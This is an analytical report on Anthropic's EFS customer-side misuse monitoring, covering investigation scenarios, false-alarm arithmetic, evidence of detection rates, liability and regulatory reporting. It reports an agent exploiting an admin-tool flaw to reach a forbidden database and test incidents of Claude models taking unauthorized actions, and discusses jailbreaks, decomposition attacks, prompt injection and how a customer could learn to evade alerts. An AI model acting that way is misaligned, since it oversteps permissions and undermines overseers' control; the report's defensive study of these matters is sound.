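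Anthropic's Admin API lets a company list and change its keys and retrieve usage reports, which should show whether the night's activity was unusual for this software. The insurer should also check the Compliance API's activity feed for new keys and new members, because a thief who reached an administrator's account could have created another way in. Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, so it remains available long after the insurer has deleted the conversations.

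The insurer can get the best evidence by comparing message IDs. If the claims software records the ID of every response it receives, the insurer can check that list against the files in EFS storage. Any stored conversation whose message IDs aren't on the list came from someone else.

This comparison also spares the investigator from reading the key's legitimate traffic, which is full of medical details from claims. The investigator needs to open only the conversations that the software didn't send, which may reveal the thief's targets and whether an attack succeeded.

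The insurer could clear the alert if the claims software did send the requests, for example because the department ran a backlog of letters overnight. The requests would also be innocent if a developer had borrowed the key for a test, but the insurer should confirm this with records from the developer's computer. Even then, it should replace the key, because at least one person had a copy they didn't need.

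On Bedrock, a thief would more likely use stolen Amazon credentials. Amazon GuardDuty, which looks for threats in a customer's Amazon account, can help detect this. AWS gives the example of a user who logs in from a new location and then removes Bedrock's Guardrails. A GuardDuty alert and a Safety Case about the same account on the same night would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

### Investigation 2: an employee misusing access

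A bank receives a Safety Case about offensive cyber work by one of its system administrators, who uses Claude Code through an EFS workspace. Over two weeks, the administrator has asked for a script that searches exported mailboxes, a way to run it without filling the logs, and help sorting messages about planned layoffs. Administrators often need such scripts, but the three requests together suggest that this administrator is reading colleagues' email.

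The bank should first copy the conversations and remove any right the administrator has to delete files from the storage. It can then cut off the administrator's access to the mailboxes, immediately if the logs show that someone is reading the mail. It shouldn't start by suspending the administrator's Claude account, because that would alert them to the investigation and wouldn't stop a script that already works.

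The mail system's logs are more important here than anything in Claude, because the conversations show only that someone asked for a script, and the bank needs to know whether anyone opened the mailboxes. The bank also needs to check login records and the administrator's assigned tasks. The login records might reveal that someone stole the administrator's credentials and was using the account, in which case the administrator is a victim.

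The EFS storage may not contain everything the administrator asked Claude, because they could also have used the chat app under Claude Enterprise. The Compliance API gives security teams access to the text of those chats. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta version that adds sessions from Claude Code and from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. But the API doesn't capture sessions on an employee's own computer if zero retention applies to them, and it provides no conversations from the Claude Platform. The bank therefore has to rely on its EFS storage for the Claude Code requests in this case.

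Only a few people should read the conversations, such as one investigator from outside the administrator's department and a lawyer, because the text may include colleagues' private messages as well as the administrator's own. If the administrator belongs to the security team, the alert has to go to someone else from the start, so the bank needs a second recipient for alerts about that team.

A written request from the legal department to search those mailboxes for a lawsuit would probably clear the administrator. Records of approved security work could help in other cases. Organizations that apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for Claude models with fewer restrictions on such work must describe the work they do. That description can explain why a company's traffic contains attack code, but it doesn't show that a particular employee had permission to attack a particular system.

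### Investigation 3: an agent that reaches an internal database

An employee at a retailer asks an agent to find out why a sales report is slow. The agent can't open the database behind the report, so it gets in through a flaw it finds in an old administration tool and fixes the problem. The employee sees only that the report is faster, so the Safety Case is the first sign that anything went wrong.

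Claude models have behaved in similar ways during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in Anthropic's own tests and one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the tests don't show how often an agent in ordinary business use would act this way.

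The retailer should stop the agent and withdraw every credential it holds, including any it obtained while working. Ending the conversation isn't enough, because the agent may have left a program running or scheduled one for later. The retailer should then fix the flaw, which a human attacker could use too. It shouldn't erase the agent's computer until someone has copied the evidence.

The stored conversations contain the commands that Claude wrote and any results the retailer's software sent back. To prove what the commands did, the retailer also needs logs from the database, the administration tool and the computer where the agent ran. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports step-by-step records to a service the customer chooses, using OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring software. These records can help put the events in order, but the retailer must have set up the export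 beforehand.

An engineer who knows the agent will have to help interpret the conversations. But the agent may have sent customer records from the database to Claude, which would put copies in the EFS storage. Someone with clearance for that database should therefore read the text and remove any customer records before sharing it with the engineer.

The investigator should read the employee's original instruction carefully. If it explicitly allowed the agent to use the administration tool to reach the database, the retailer may be able to clear the alert. "Do whatever it takes" is not explicit permission, and employees should be given clearer guidance on writing instructions if they use phrases like that. The investigator should also check what the agent read before it changed course, because a web page or document can contain hidden instructions for an AI model, which is called prompt injection.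 If the investigator finds such instructions, the retailer should look for an outside attacker.

### How many alerts will be false?

Suppose a company has a million sessions a month, of which 20 involve misuse. Its monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of EFS.

The monitor then produces 20 × 0.9 = 18 true alerts. It also produces 999,980 ÷ 10,000, or about 100, false ones. Most alerts are false even though the monitor is right about 99.99% of harmless sessions, because those sessions outnumber the misuse by about 50,000 to 1. A monitor that makes a tenth as many false accusations is much more useful:

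| | 1 in 10,000 wrongly flagged | 1 in 100,000 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per month | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts per month | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 64% |
| Misuse sessions missed | 2 | 2 |
| Staff time at one hour per alert | 118 hours | 28 hours |

An analyst works about 160 hours a month, so reviewing the first monitor's alerts takes roughly three quarters of one analyst's time, and reviewing the second's takes less than a fifth. The hour per alert is also an assumption. An analyst might clear an alert about a borrowed key in ten minutes, while the bank's investigation could take weeks.

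The first monitor also makes it harder for the analyst to stay attentive. Only 15% of its alerts are true, so any ten in a row have about a one-in-five chance of all being false. An analyst who has just cleared ten false alerts may check the next one less carefully.

Most companies probably have less misuse than this. With one misuse session in a million, the first monitor would still produce about 100 false alerts, and fewer than 1% of all alerts would be true. A security team there could do everything right and still find no misuse for months.

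Other logs can help the team decide which alerts to read first. Suppose all 118 alerts concern stolen credentials, and a login from a new location accompanies half of the true ones but only 1 in 50 of the false ones. Eleven alerts will have such a login, and nine of them will be true. The team should investigate all eleven immediately. It can't ignore the other 107, because they include the remaining nine true alerts.

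The calculation treats every session separately, but EFS is designed not to. If one thief is behind all 20 misuse sessions, the monitoring might combine them into a single Safety Case. False alerts may also share a cause. A security program that tests the company's website every night could produce most of them, and the team could clear those together. But ignoring that program's alerts from then on would be risky, because anyone who stole its key could attack websites unnoticed.

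False alerts also make automatic responses dangerous. If the company set its software to disable a key after every alert, the first monitor's false alerts would interrupt someone's work about 100 times a month. Disabling a key automatically makes more sense when losing it would do little harm, or when a second log supports the suspicion.

The number of staff a company needs depends on the hours it covers as well as the number of alerts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees once holidays are included, even if only one alert arrives each day. Large banks already have such teams. For other companies, the need for night shifts depends on how quickly Safety Cases arrive. If they take a day, a company loses little by waiting until morning to read them.

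Smaller companies can pay a security provider to watch their alerts. eSentire, for example, offers round-the-clock monitoring of Claude through the Compliance API, though Anthropic's description of the service doesn't mention EFS. Safety Cases suit this arrangement well because they contain no conversations. An outside analyst could check an alert against login records and call the company if it looked serious, and the company's own staff would then read the conversations.

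## What evidence is there that the monitoring works?

There is very little public evidence about EFS itself. Anthropic called its safeguards "state-of-the-art" in September but published no measurements with the announcement, and Pogorelec's account of the November beta contains none either. The missing figures include:

- the share of real misuse that EFS detects
- the share of alerts that turn out to be false
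- the time between suspicious activity and the alert
- the number of organizations that use EFS, and how much traffic it monitors
- the number of Safety Cases so far, and how many of them customers have confirmed

The "more than 100 customers" in the announcement helped to design EFS, so that number isn't a count of users.

The beta opened on 23 November, so few customers can have confirmed a case yet. But Anthropic could have measured detection without them. It has stored Fable conversations since June, and it could have mixed invented attacks into them and counted how many the monitoring found. It may have done this without publishing the results, so a company considering EFS has reason to ask.

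Endorsements of EFS don't show that the monitoring works. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, praised EFS in November for keeping companies in control of their data "without abandoning frontier-model safety". Like the customers' statements in September, his praise is a judgment about the design.

### Blocking single requests

Most of Anthropic's published figures concern the real-time classifiers, and several measure how much less often the classifiers now interrupt people. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 figures below in September, and Pogorelec (2026) reported the Fable 5.2 figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

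| Safeguards | Compared with | What Anthropic counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Fable 5's earlier safeguards | Interventions per Claude Code session | About 60% |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, biology | Safeguards at Fable 5's launch | Blocks of harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine | 85% |
| Fable 5.2, cybersecurity | Fable 5.1 | All blocks | About 60% |
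| Fable 5.2, biology | Fable 5.1 | All blocks | About 40% |
| Fable 5.2, overall | Fable 5.1 | All blocks | About 55% |

If the two cybersecurity figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did at first. This is a rough estimate because the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figure also covers the chat app and Cowork.

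Anthropic also described the September improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same as 60% fewer interventions. If 80 of every 100 interventions were mistakes and 20 stopped real threats, cutting the mistakes by 60% would leave 32 mistakes and 20 correct interventions, a drop of only 48% overall. The two figures match only if nearly all the interventions were mistakes, or if the classifiers also stopped fewer real threats.

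Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked. This helps security engineers, but it doesn't mean the classifiers have become better at telling them from criminals.

Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifiers still stop attacks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, and it has some test results for the earlier models:

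- In June, an outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's own test also stopped Fable from making progress on attack tasks, but that test didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards.
- A classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return in July blocked the jailbreak behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported.
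- For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organizations and automated tests from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

These are good results for the classifiers but weak evidence about EFS. The partner's requests in June were "single-turn", meaning one message and one answer, but EFS is meant to catch attacks that no single message reveals. Good classifiers could make EFS less valuable, because they leave less misuse for it to find.

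According to an early figure, safeguards triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The Hacker News points out that this includes sessions that were rightly blocked, so the figure is only an upper limit on the share of sessions the classifiers wrongly interrupted.

### Judging a whole conversation

In October, researchers at Anthropic published a detection rate and a false-positive rate for a newer method. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude judges each conversation right after it responds. Following a short added instruction, Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should look, and adds one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

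On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, far too many for a customer's security team to review. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most urgent flags.

The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also miss misuse. If the classifier catches 80% of real misuse and self-assessment finds 78% of those cases, self-assessment finds 62% of the total that way. It might also find some or all of the 20% that the classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%.

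The method also has a likely weakness. The spies in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. If this story misled a model during the work, the same story may still mislead the model when it judges the conversation a moment later.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A monitor could also compare many of these short assessments without rereading the conversations, but it is unclear whether EFS does this.

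### Connecting many requests

Anthropic's monitoring of conversation summaries is the closest thing to EFS that the company has described publicly, but *Building safeguards for Claude* reports no detection or false-alarm rate for that method.

Academic researchers have tested something similar on a smaller scale. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) split harmful tasks, including question answering, image generation and agent work, into harmless-looking pieces. These attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then added a small model that judged each new piece together with the earlier ones, and it stopped 93% of attacks. It still worked when they mixed unrelated tasks in with the harmful ones.

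This supports Anthropic's basic argument that a monitor can recognize an attack from its pieces when it has them together. But the researchers gave their monitor the right sequence to read. EFS has the harder task of first finding the few related requests among a company's ordinary traffic, where they may be weeks apart and come from different accounts. A monitor that succeeded 93% of the time in the experiment could therefore succeed much less often at a bank.

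Real investigations provide more realistic evidence, but it is harder to quantify. The selected cases in Anthropic's September threat intelligence report show that the company can find misuse campaigns when its staff can read the conversations, but EFS deliberately removes those staff from the process.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

An outside organization has reviewed some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the review concerned a different risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. As part of this argument, it describes how the company monitors its internal use of Claude, with automated systems checking much of that activity after the fact.

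METR assessed the argument on 20 October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

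METR also had examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Based on these, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's finding is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's public descriptions of its monitoring until someone with access to the details has checked them. But the review isn't evidence that EFS works badly. METR was concerned with what a misaligned model might do, while EFS mostly looks for people who misuse a model or steal access to it. The internal monitoring also covers Anthropic's own employees and agents, whose work differs from that of a hospital or an insurer.

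The *Risk Report* also contains a section on evaluations of the automated internal monitoring. Anthropic therefore has some experience testing this kind of system, and publishing an evaluation of EFS would not be very different from what it has already done.

### Can EFS find an attack on several customers?

An attacker can use accounts from several companies, as the hacktivist with the stolen API keys did. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can compare conversations from all the companies on its own platform, but EFS keeps each company's conversations separate.

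An example shows what comparing companies can add. Suppose the number of requests refused at one company varies randomly around an average of four a night, and an attacker adds three. The total is then about seven. About one ordinary night in nine has seven or more, so nobody is likely to notice.

If the attacker does the same at 25 companies, the combined total rises from about 100 to 175. That total normally varies by only about 10 either way, so the attack would be obvious. But this works only if the monitor combines the right 25 companies. Across 1,000 companies, the attacker's 75 requests would be added to about 4,000 ordinary refusals, which vary by about 63 from night to night, and the attack would again be hard to spot.

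The monitor therefore needs a clue that links the affected companies, such as a shared network address or the same odd wording. Anthropic's systems could look for such clues without copying whole conversations, for example by turning each suspicious prompt into a short fingerprint and comparing the fingerprints. A law firm might still reasonably object, because a person who guessed the text of a prompt could compute its fingerprint and confirm the guess.

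It is unclear whether EFS compares activity across companies. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but one company can have many accounts, so the phrase could also describe a system that studies each company separately.

The problem is harder when the customers use different clouds. If a thief used one customer's access through Bedrock and another's through the Claude API, Amazon's systems would hold part of the evidence and Anthropic's the rest, so each might miss the campaign. If either company did find it, it could warn the other, and Anthropic says it already shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate.

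### Can the classifiers learn from their mistakes?

According to Forrester, the stated purposes of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule included catching new jailbreaks and reducing false positives. EFS makes both harder because Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations its systems flag, and Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on them.

Customers can supply some of the missing evidence. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. These reports are more useful when they are detailed. If a bank reports only that 40 alerts were false, Anthropic can make that type of alert less sensitive, but it may then miss real attacks elsewhere. If the bank explains that all 40 came from one approved security test, Anthropic might be able to exclude such tests more precisely.

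The customer may also be a better judge of misuse than Anthropic. Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work, such as developing an exploit, is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. A bank can check whether it approved a test, but an outside reviewer reading the same conversation may see only convincing attack code and an unverified claim of authorization.

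A customer's reports can cover only activity that EFS flagged. If customers confirm 60 of 100 alerts, Anthropic knows that 60% of the alerts were right, but not what share of attacks the monitoring caught, which could be 60 of 65 or 60 of 600. A customer may discover a missed attack later, for instance when a victim complains, but many will probably never be discovered.

Anthropic can still improve the classifiers with invented examples, outside tests and, where its terms allow, conversations from other accounts. How well this works for EFS depends on how closely the examples resemble the customers' work. A classifier that has learned to ignore students' questions about cells may still flag a drug company's research on toxins. The large reduction in mistaken biology blocks was for elementary questions, so it doesn't show that Anthropic can achieve the same for specialists whose conversations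 it can't read.

### A test with planted attacks

The best way to measure how much EFS misses is to plant attacks that the testers know about. An independent group could run invented campaigns through test accounts at several volunteer companies. The group would need Anthropic's permission, because the campaigns would otherwise violate the Usage Policy. The testers should own the computers they attack, so that a successful break-in harms nobody. For biology, they could ask about a harmless organism that Anthropic's systems treat as dangerous during the test.

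The campaigns should cover the main kinds of misuse that EFS is for, including attacks split into small pieces, stolen keys and agents that exceed their instructions. They should range in length from a day to a month, and in scale from one account to several accounts or companies. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) already automates part of this work. It describes a system that generates attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, and ways to evaluate defenses against them.

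The testers also need harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an approved security test or the insurer's software processing a backlog of claims letters at night. They should record who authorized each task before the test begins, so that nobody can decide afterwards that an alert was justified. The people who run the monitoring and review the alerts shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers.

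For comparison, testers should run the same campaigns through request-level screening alone. If that screening catches 150 of 200 planted attacks and EFS catches 160, storing every conversation achieves little. If the screening catches 40 and EFS catches 160, Anthropic's argument for cross-request monitoring is strong.

The published results must include how many attacks the testers planted as well as how many EFS detected, because readers need both numbers to calculate the detection rate. Even then, considerable uncertainty remains. If EFS detects 45 of 50 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. To compare four kinds of attack with even the precision of the 50-attack test, the testers need about 200 campaigns in total, or about 50 of each kind.

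Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many more sessions, but customers' ordinary traffic can supply them. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 sessions. A company with a million sessions a month has that many in about nine days. Its own staff could check the alerts and publish only the counts, so no outsider would have to read its conversations.

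The testers should also publish how long each alert took and how many alerts each campaign produced. They should keep the exact prompts private, so Anthropic can't tune the monitoring to them and attackers can't study them.

Even a good result would only cover attacks similar to those that testers can think of, and a patient intelligence service may do something else. Anthropic also changes its models and safeguards every few months, so it would have to repeat the test. Amazon and Google would need separate tests of the monitoring they run themselves.

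## Who answers for misuse when the customer investigates?

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's approved reviewers can read a flagged conversation and decide whether it shows misuse. The customer's staff decide instead under EFS with human review off. In Anthropic's September announcement, one customer welcomes having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected".

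EFS shifted legal responsibility much less than it shifted decision-making. Customers were responsible for their accounts before EFS, and Anthropic can still cut off their access. But the customer now usually knows the most about an incident, while legal duties to report it to the authorities, where they exist, fall mostly on Anthropic.

### What the customer has to do

Anthropic's public contract terms don't mention Safety Cases. They set no deadline for opening one and don't require the customer to investigate it or report the result.

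Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard agreement for businesses, contain broader duties. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. It must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised the account, and it must cooperate with reasonable requests for information that help Anthropic enforce its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude.

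The insurer with the stolen API key would therefore have to tell Anthropic once it confirmed the theft, but a bank that caught an administrator using Claude to read colleagues' email would have to report it only if Anthropic asked.

The duty to report a compromised account depends on what the customer believes, so a customer that reviews its alerts may take on a duty it could have avoided by leaving them unopened. An arbitrator might decide that an unopened alert was warning enough, but the terms don't settle this.

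EFS customers may have agreed to terms beyond the public ones. Abdullahi describes security teams that report back to Anthropic, which may reflect such terms or only how Anthropic expects customers to behave.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* take priority over the commercial terms, and their clause on Covered Models lets Anthropic retain and review inputs and outputs despite any zero-retention promise. Read literally, the clause would override EFS ZDR too. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend that, but customers should still make sure that their EFS agreement takes priority over the clause.

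### Suspension without reading the conversation

Anthropic can suspend a customer without reading anything the customer wrote. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to warn, limit, suspend or terminate users it suspects of a violation. The commercial terms require slightly more than suspicion, because Anthropic must reasonably believe that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. Neither document requires a person to look at the evidence first. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access after the customer fixes the problem, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

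It is debatable whether an automated flag alone makes such a belief reasonable. In the earlier example, where only 15% of alerts were true, suspending someone after each alert would usually be a mistake. Several alerts about one account, followed by no reply when Anthropic asks about them, would be much better grounds.

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, and the company complained that it could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored the service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

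A company with EFS could defend itself better, because it could search its stored conversations and show Anthropic the relevant ones. Under Legacy ZDR, neither side would normally have a record that could settle the argument.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS may ask the customer for information if its systems detect a possible violation, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. It sends these requests to the email address on the account, so a bank with analysts reviewing Safety Cases around the clock could still lose access if nobody checks that address.

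### What Anthropic still learns

On the Claude API, Anthropic's systems create the Safety Case, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's staff can see it afterwards, or even count how many each customer has received. The privacy promise Pogorelec reports covers the content of conversations, and a Safety Case contains no such content, so Anthropic could keep a copy without breaking that promise. Keeping one would be sensible, because Anthropic could then notice if a customer received 12 alerts about one account in a week and did nothing.

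Anthropic probably learns less on Bedrock. In April, AWS said that it might share anonymized classifier metrics with the companies whose models it offers. A later edition of the page, for Amazon's European cloud, omits this. Even if AWS still shares these metrics, Anthropic could learn from them that attacks were increasing but not which customer to ask.

### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose an employee of the insurer uses Claude to break into a retailer's systems, and the retailer sues Anthropic. Under the commercial terms, the insurer has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, because the claim concerns use that violates the Usage Policy. The usual limit on damages, the fees paid over the past 12 months, doesn't apply here. The insurer is excused from this obligation to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

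It is less clear who answers for misuse by a thief using the insurer's key. The insurer is responsible for all activity under its account, which favors Anthropic. But its duty to defend Anthropic covers use by the insurer and its "Users", meaning its own customers and end users, and a thief doesn't obviously count as one.

The insurer could recover very little from Anthropic if EFS missed the attack. EFS is in beta, and Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000, or to the past year's fees if those are lower. A company that relies on EFS to catch a stolen key therefore carries nearly all the risk.

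These terms give customers a strong financial reason to stop misuse but no reason to tell the victim, who might then sue.

### Why customers may be the better judges

A bank knows which security tests it has approved. It can also interview the person involved and examine their computer, neither of which Anthropic can do, however good its reviewers are.

Many companies also already have staff who investigate misuse. Businesses told Anthropic that they had long monitored employees for insider risk, such as data theft, and now wanted help doing the same for agents. Their reviewers are already cleared to see sensitive material, so no one new has to read a suspicious conversation.

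Regulated companies also have their own supervisors. Help Net Security notes that bank examiners care about who holds the data and when a person may look at it. An examiner could ask a bank how it handled its Safety Cases, while no customer could be sure of finding out how Anthropic's reviewers handled theirs.

These reasons are good when the company is the victim of the misuse or when one employee broke its rules, as with stolen keys, rogue administrators and agents that go too far. They are weaker when the company itself gains from the misuse.

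### When the alert reaches the wrong people

Suppose a small consulting firm uses Claude to hack its clients' competitors. EFS would send the alerts to the firm itself, which could then vary its methods, see which ones produced a Safety Case, and learn to avoid detection. Under the 30-day rule, by contrast, the firm might not learn that Anthropic had noticed until it lost its account.

Anthropic's best defense is that it chooses who gets EFS, so a firm like this would have to pass as a legitimate business. The real-time classifiers would still block some of its requests. But approval is only a partial safeguard, because attackers can pose as a security firm to Anthropic's staff, as the 2025 spies did to Claude. Sending Anthropic a copy of the most serious alerts, without any conversation text, would fix much of this weakness.

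Even an honest company may prefer to keep misuse quiet. If a bank discovers that an employee used Claude to attack another company, its lawyers may advise it to dismiss the employee, secure its systems and tell no one. The bank still has strong reasons to stop the attack, which matters most. It also risks a worse scandal if the story comes out later, especially if someone has deleted the evidence. But even if the bank stops the attack, the victim may still need to know which data the attacker took.

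Small teams may not read their alerts. Anthropic can reply that most companies with EFS are large, and that smaller ones can hire a monitoring service or choose 30-day retention. It could also require each customer to name a contact, and follow up on alerts that nobody opens. A small team might also ask Claude to sort the alerts. This is allowed, but if the team uses Claude's recommendation to discipline an employee, the Usage Policy requires a qualified person to review the recommendation first. The company must also tell the employee that it used AI.

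Threats to outsiders are the hardest case. US law generally doesn't require a company to report a crime it discovers or to warn a stranger about it. If the insurer finds that a thief used its key to probe a political party's website, it can replace the key without telling the party, which may never learn that it was a target. The 30-day rule didn't guarantee a warning either. Anthropic promises to tell the authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material, but its Usage Policy contains no similar promise about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

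Anthropic has often warned people voluntarily, though. During the ten days it spent mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, it notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. If that campaign had run through stolen keys from EFS customers, Anthropic's staff couldn't have read the conversations to identify the targets. Customers could pass on what they found, and banks already exchange information about attacks through industry groups. But each customer would have to recognize that its own case was part of a larger campaign.

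Anthropic could also have trouble sharing what it does know. Under the commercial terms, a customer's inputs and outputs are confidential, and Anthropic may disclose them to outsiders only when the law or a court requires it, which doesn't cover a voluntary warning to a victim. Anthropic may have broader rights under other agreements, and a warning such as "someone is probing your website" wouldn't have to reveal any conversation. An EFS agreement that expressly allowed such warnings would remove the doubt.

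How serious these losses are depends on whether EFS is compared with Legacy ZDR or with the 30-day rule. EFS customers would otherwise want zero retention, and under Legacy ZDR neither they nor Anthropic would have found much of this misuse. EFS therefore puts more people in a position to give a warning, though Anthropic is less able to give one than it would be under the 30-day rule.

### Two older ways to divide the work

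Cloud companies have long shared responsibility for security with their customers. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes "security of the cloud", which is Amazon's job, from "security in the cloud", which is the customer's. Amazon protects the systems that run its services and the data centers that house them, including from burglars. The customer protects what it puts there, for instance by choosing who may open a file, so a company that accidentally makes its client list public is responsible for the leak.

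EFS divides the work in a similar way. The provider runs the detection, and the customer protects its keys, secures its storage and reads its alerts. This division is reasonable when a mistake mostly hurts the customer that made it, but it leaves largely open what anyone owes to a third party whose systems are under attack.

Banks have stricter duties because money laundering mostly harms people outside the bank. A US bank that detects a suspicious transaction above a certain size, often $5,000, must report it to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. It normally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It may not tell the suspect about the report. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over reporting, and examiners check whether its system works.

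When a bank suspects card fraud, it contacts the customer, who is the likely victim and can immediately say whether a purchase was genuine. Money laundering is different because the account holder may be the criminal. EFS treats all misuse like card fraud, which works well for a stolen API key but badly for the consulting firm.

| Feature | Cloud security | US bank reporting | EFS, from public terms and descriptions |
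|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The customer, for its own data and settings | The bank, not the account holder | The customer |
| Deadline | Depends on the contract and other laws | Usually 30 days to report | None |
| Report to an outside authority | Only where other laws require it | Required | Only where other laws require it |
| Rule against alerting the suspect | No | Yes | No; the alert goes to the account holder |
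| Legal protection for reporting | No general protection | Yes | None specific to EFS |
| Outside inspection | Audits, often voluntary | Government examiners | None specific to EFS |
| Penalty for ignoring warnings | Mostly losses and lawsuits | Fines and criminal charges | Possible suspension |

Banks can face heavy penalties for weak controls against money laundering. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. But heavy penalties also encourage banks to report too much. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and critics argue that the institutions file many of these mainly to protect themselves.

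Copying the whole system would therefore be a mistake, especially if most Safety Cases are false alarms. A narrower rule could cover only serious misuse that the customer has confirmed. Within a few days, the customer would tell Anthropic the alert number, the type of misuse and whether anyone outside the company was in danger. It would not have to hand over any conversations. Alerts that suggest the customer itself is responsible for the misuse would need a different route, because such a customer won't confirm them.

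### Can Anthropic meet its own legal duties?

Anthropic has reporting duties that it can't pass to its customers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Anthropic has signed the code of practice that explains how to comply.

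California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a similar duty.

| Rule | Event | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
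| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. A developer that can't read its customers' conversations can therefore meet every deadline while reporting few incidents.

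The AI Act's duty to "keep track" of incidents suggests that a developer can't just wait to hear about them. The code of practice mentions police and media reports, social media and incident databases as places to look. Under the code, developers should also make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them. Anthropic can do all of this without opening a customer's storage.

A complete report is harder for Anthropic to produce because, with EFS, the customer has most of the evidence. Under the code, the report should include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The code allows a developer to record that it doesn't yet have some of this information, so Anthropic can send a first report on time, but it would have to ask the customer for the rest. The commercial terms require customers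 to answer questions about compliance with the Usage Policy, but they don't mention Anthropic's own reports to regulators. This gap is small in practice, since most serious incidents would involve a suspected violation of that policy.

Few Safety Cases would trigger the California law. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A stolen key or an administrator reading email does far less harm than that.

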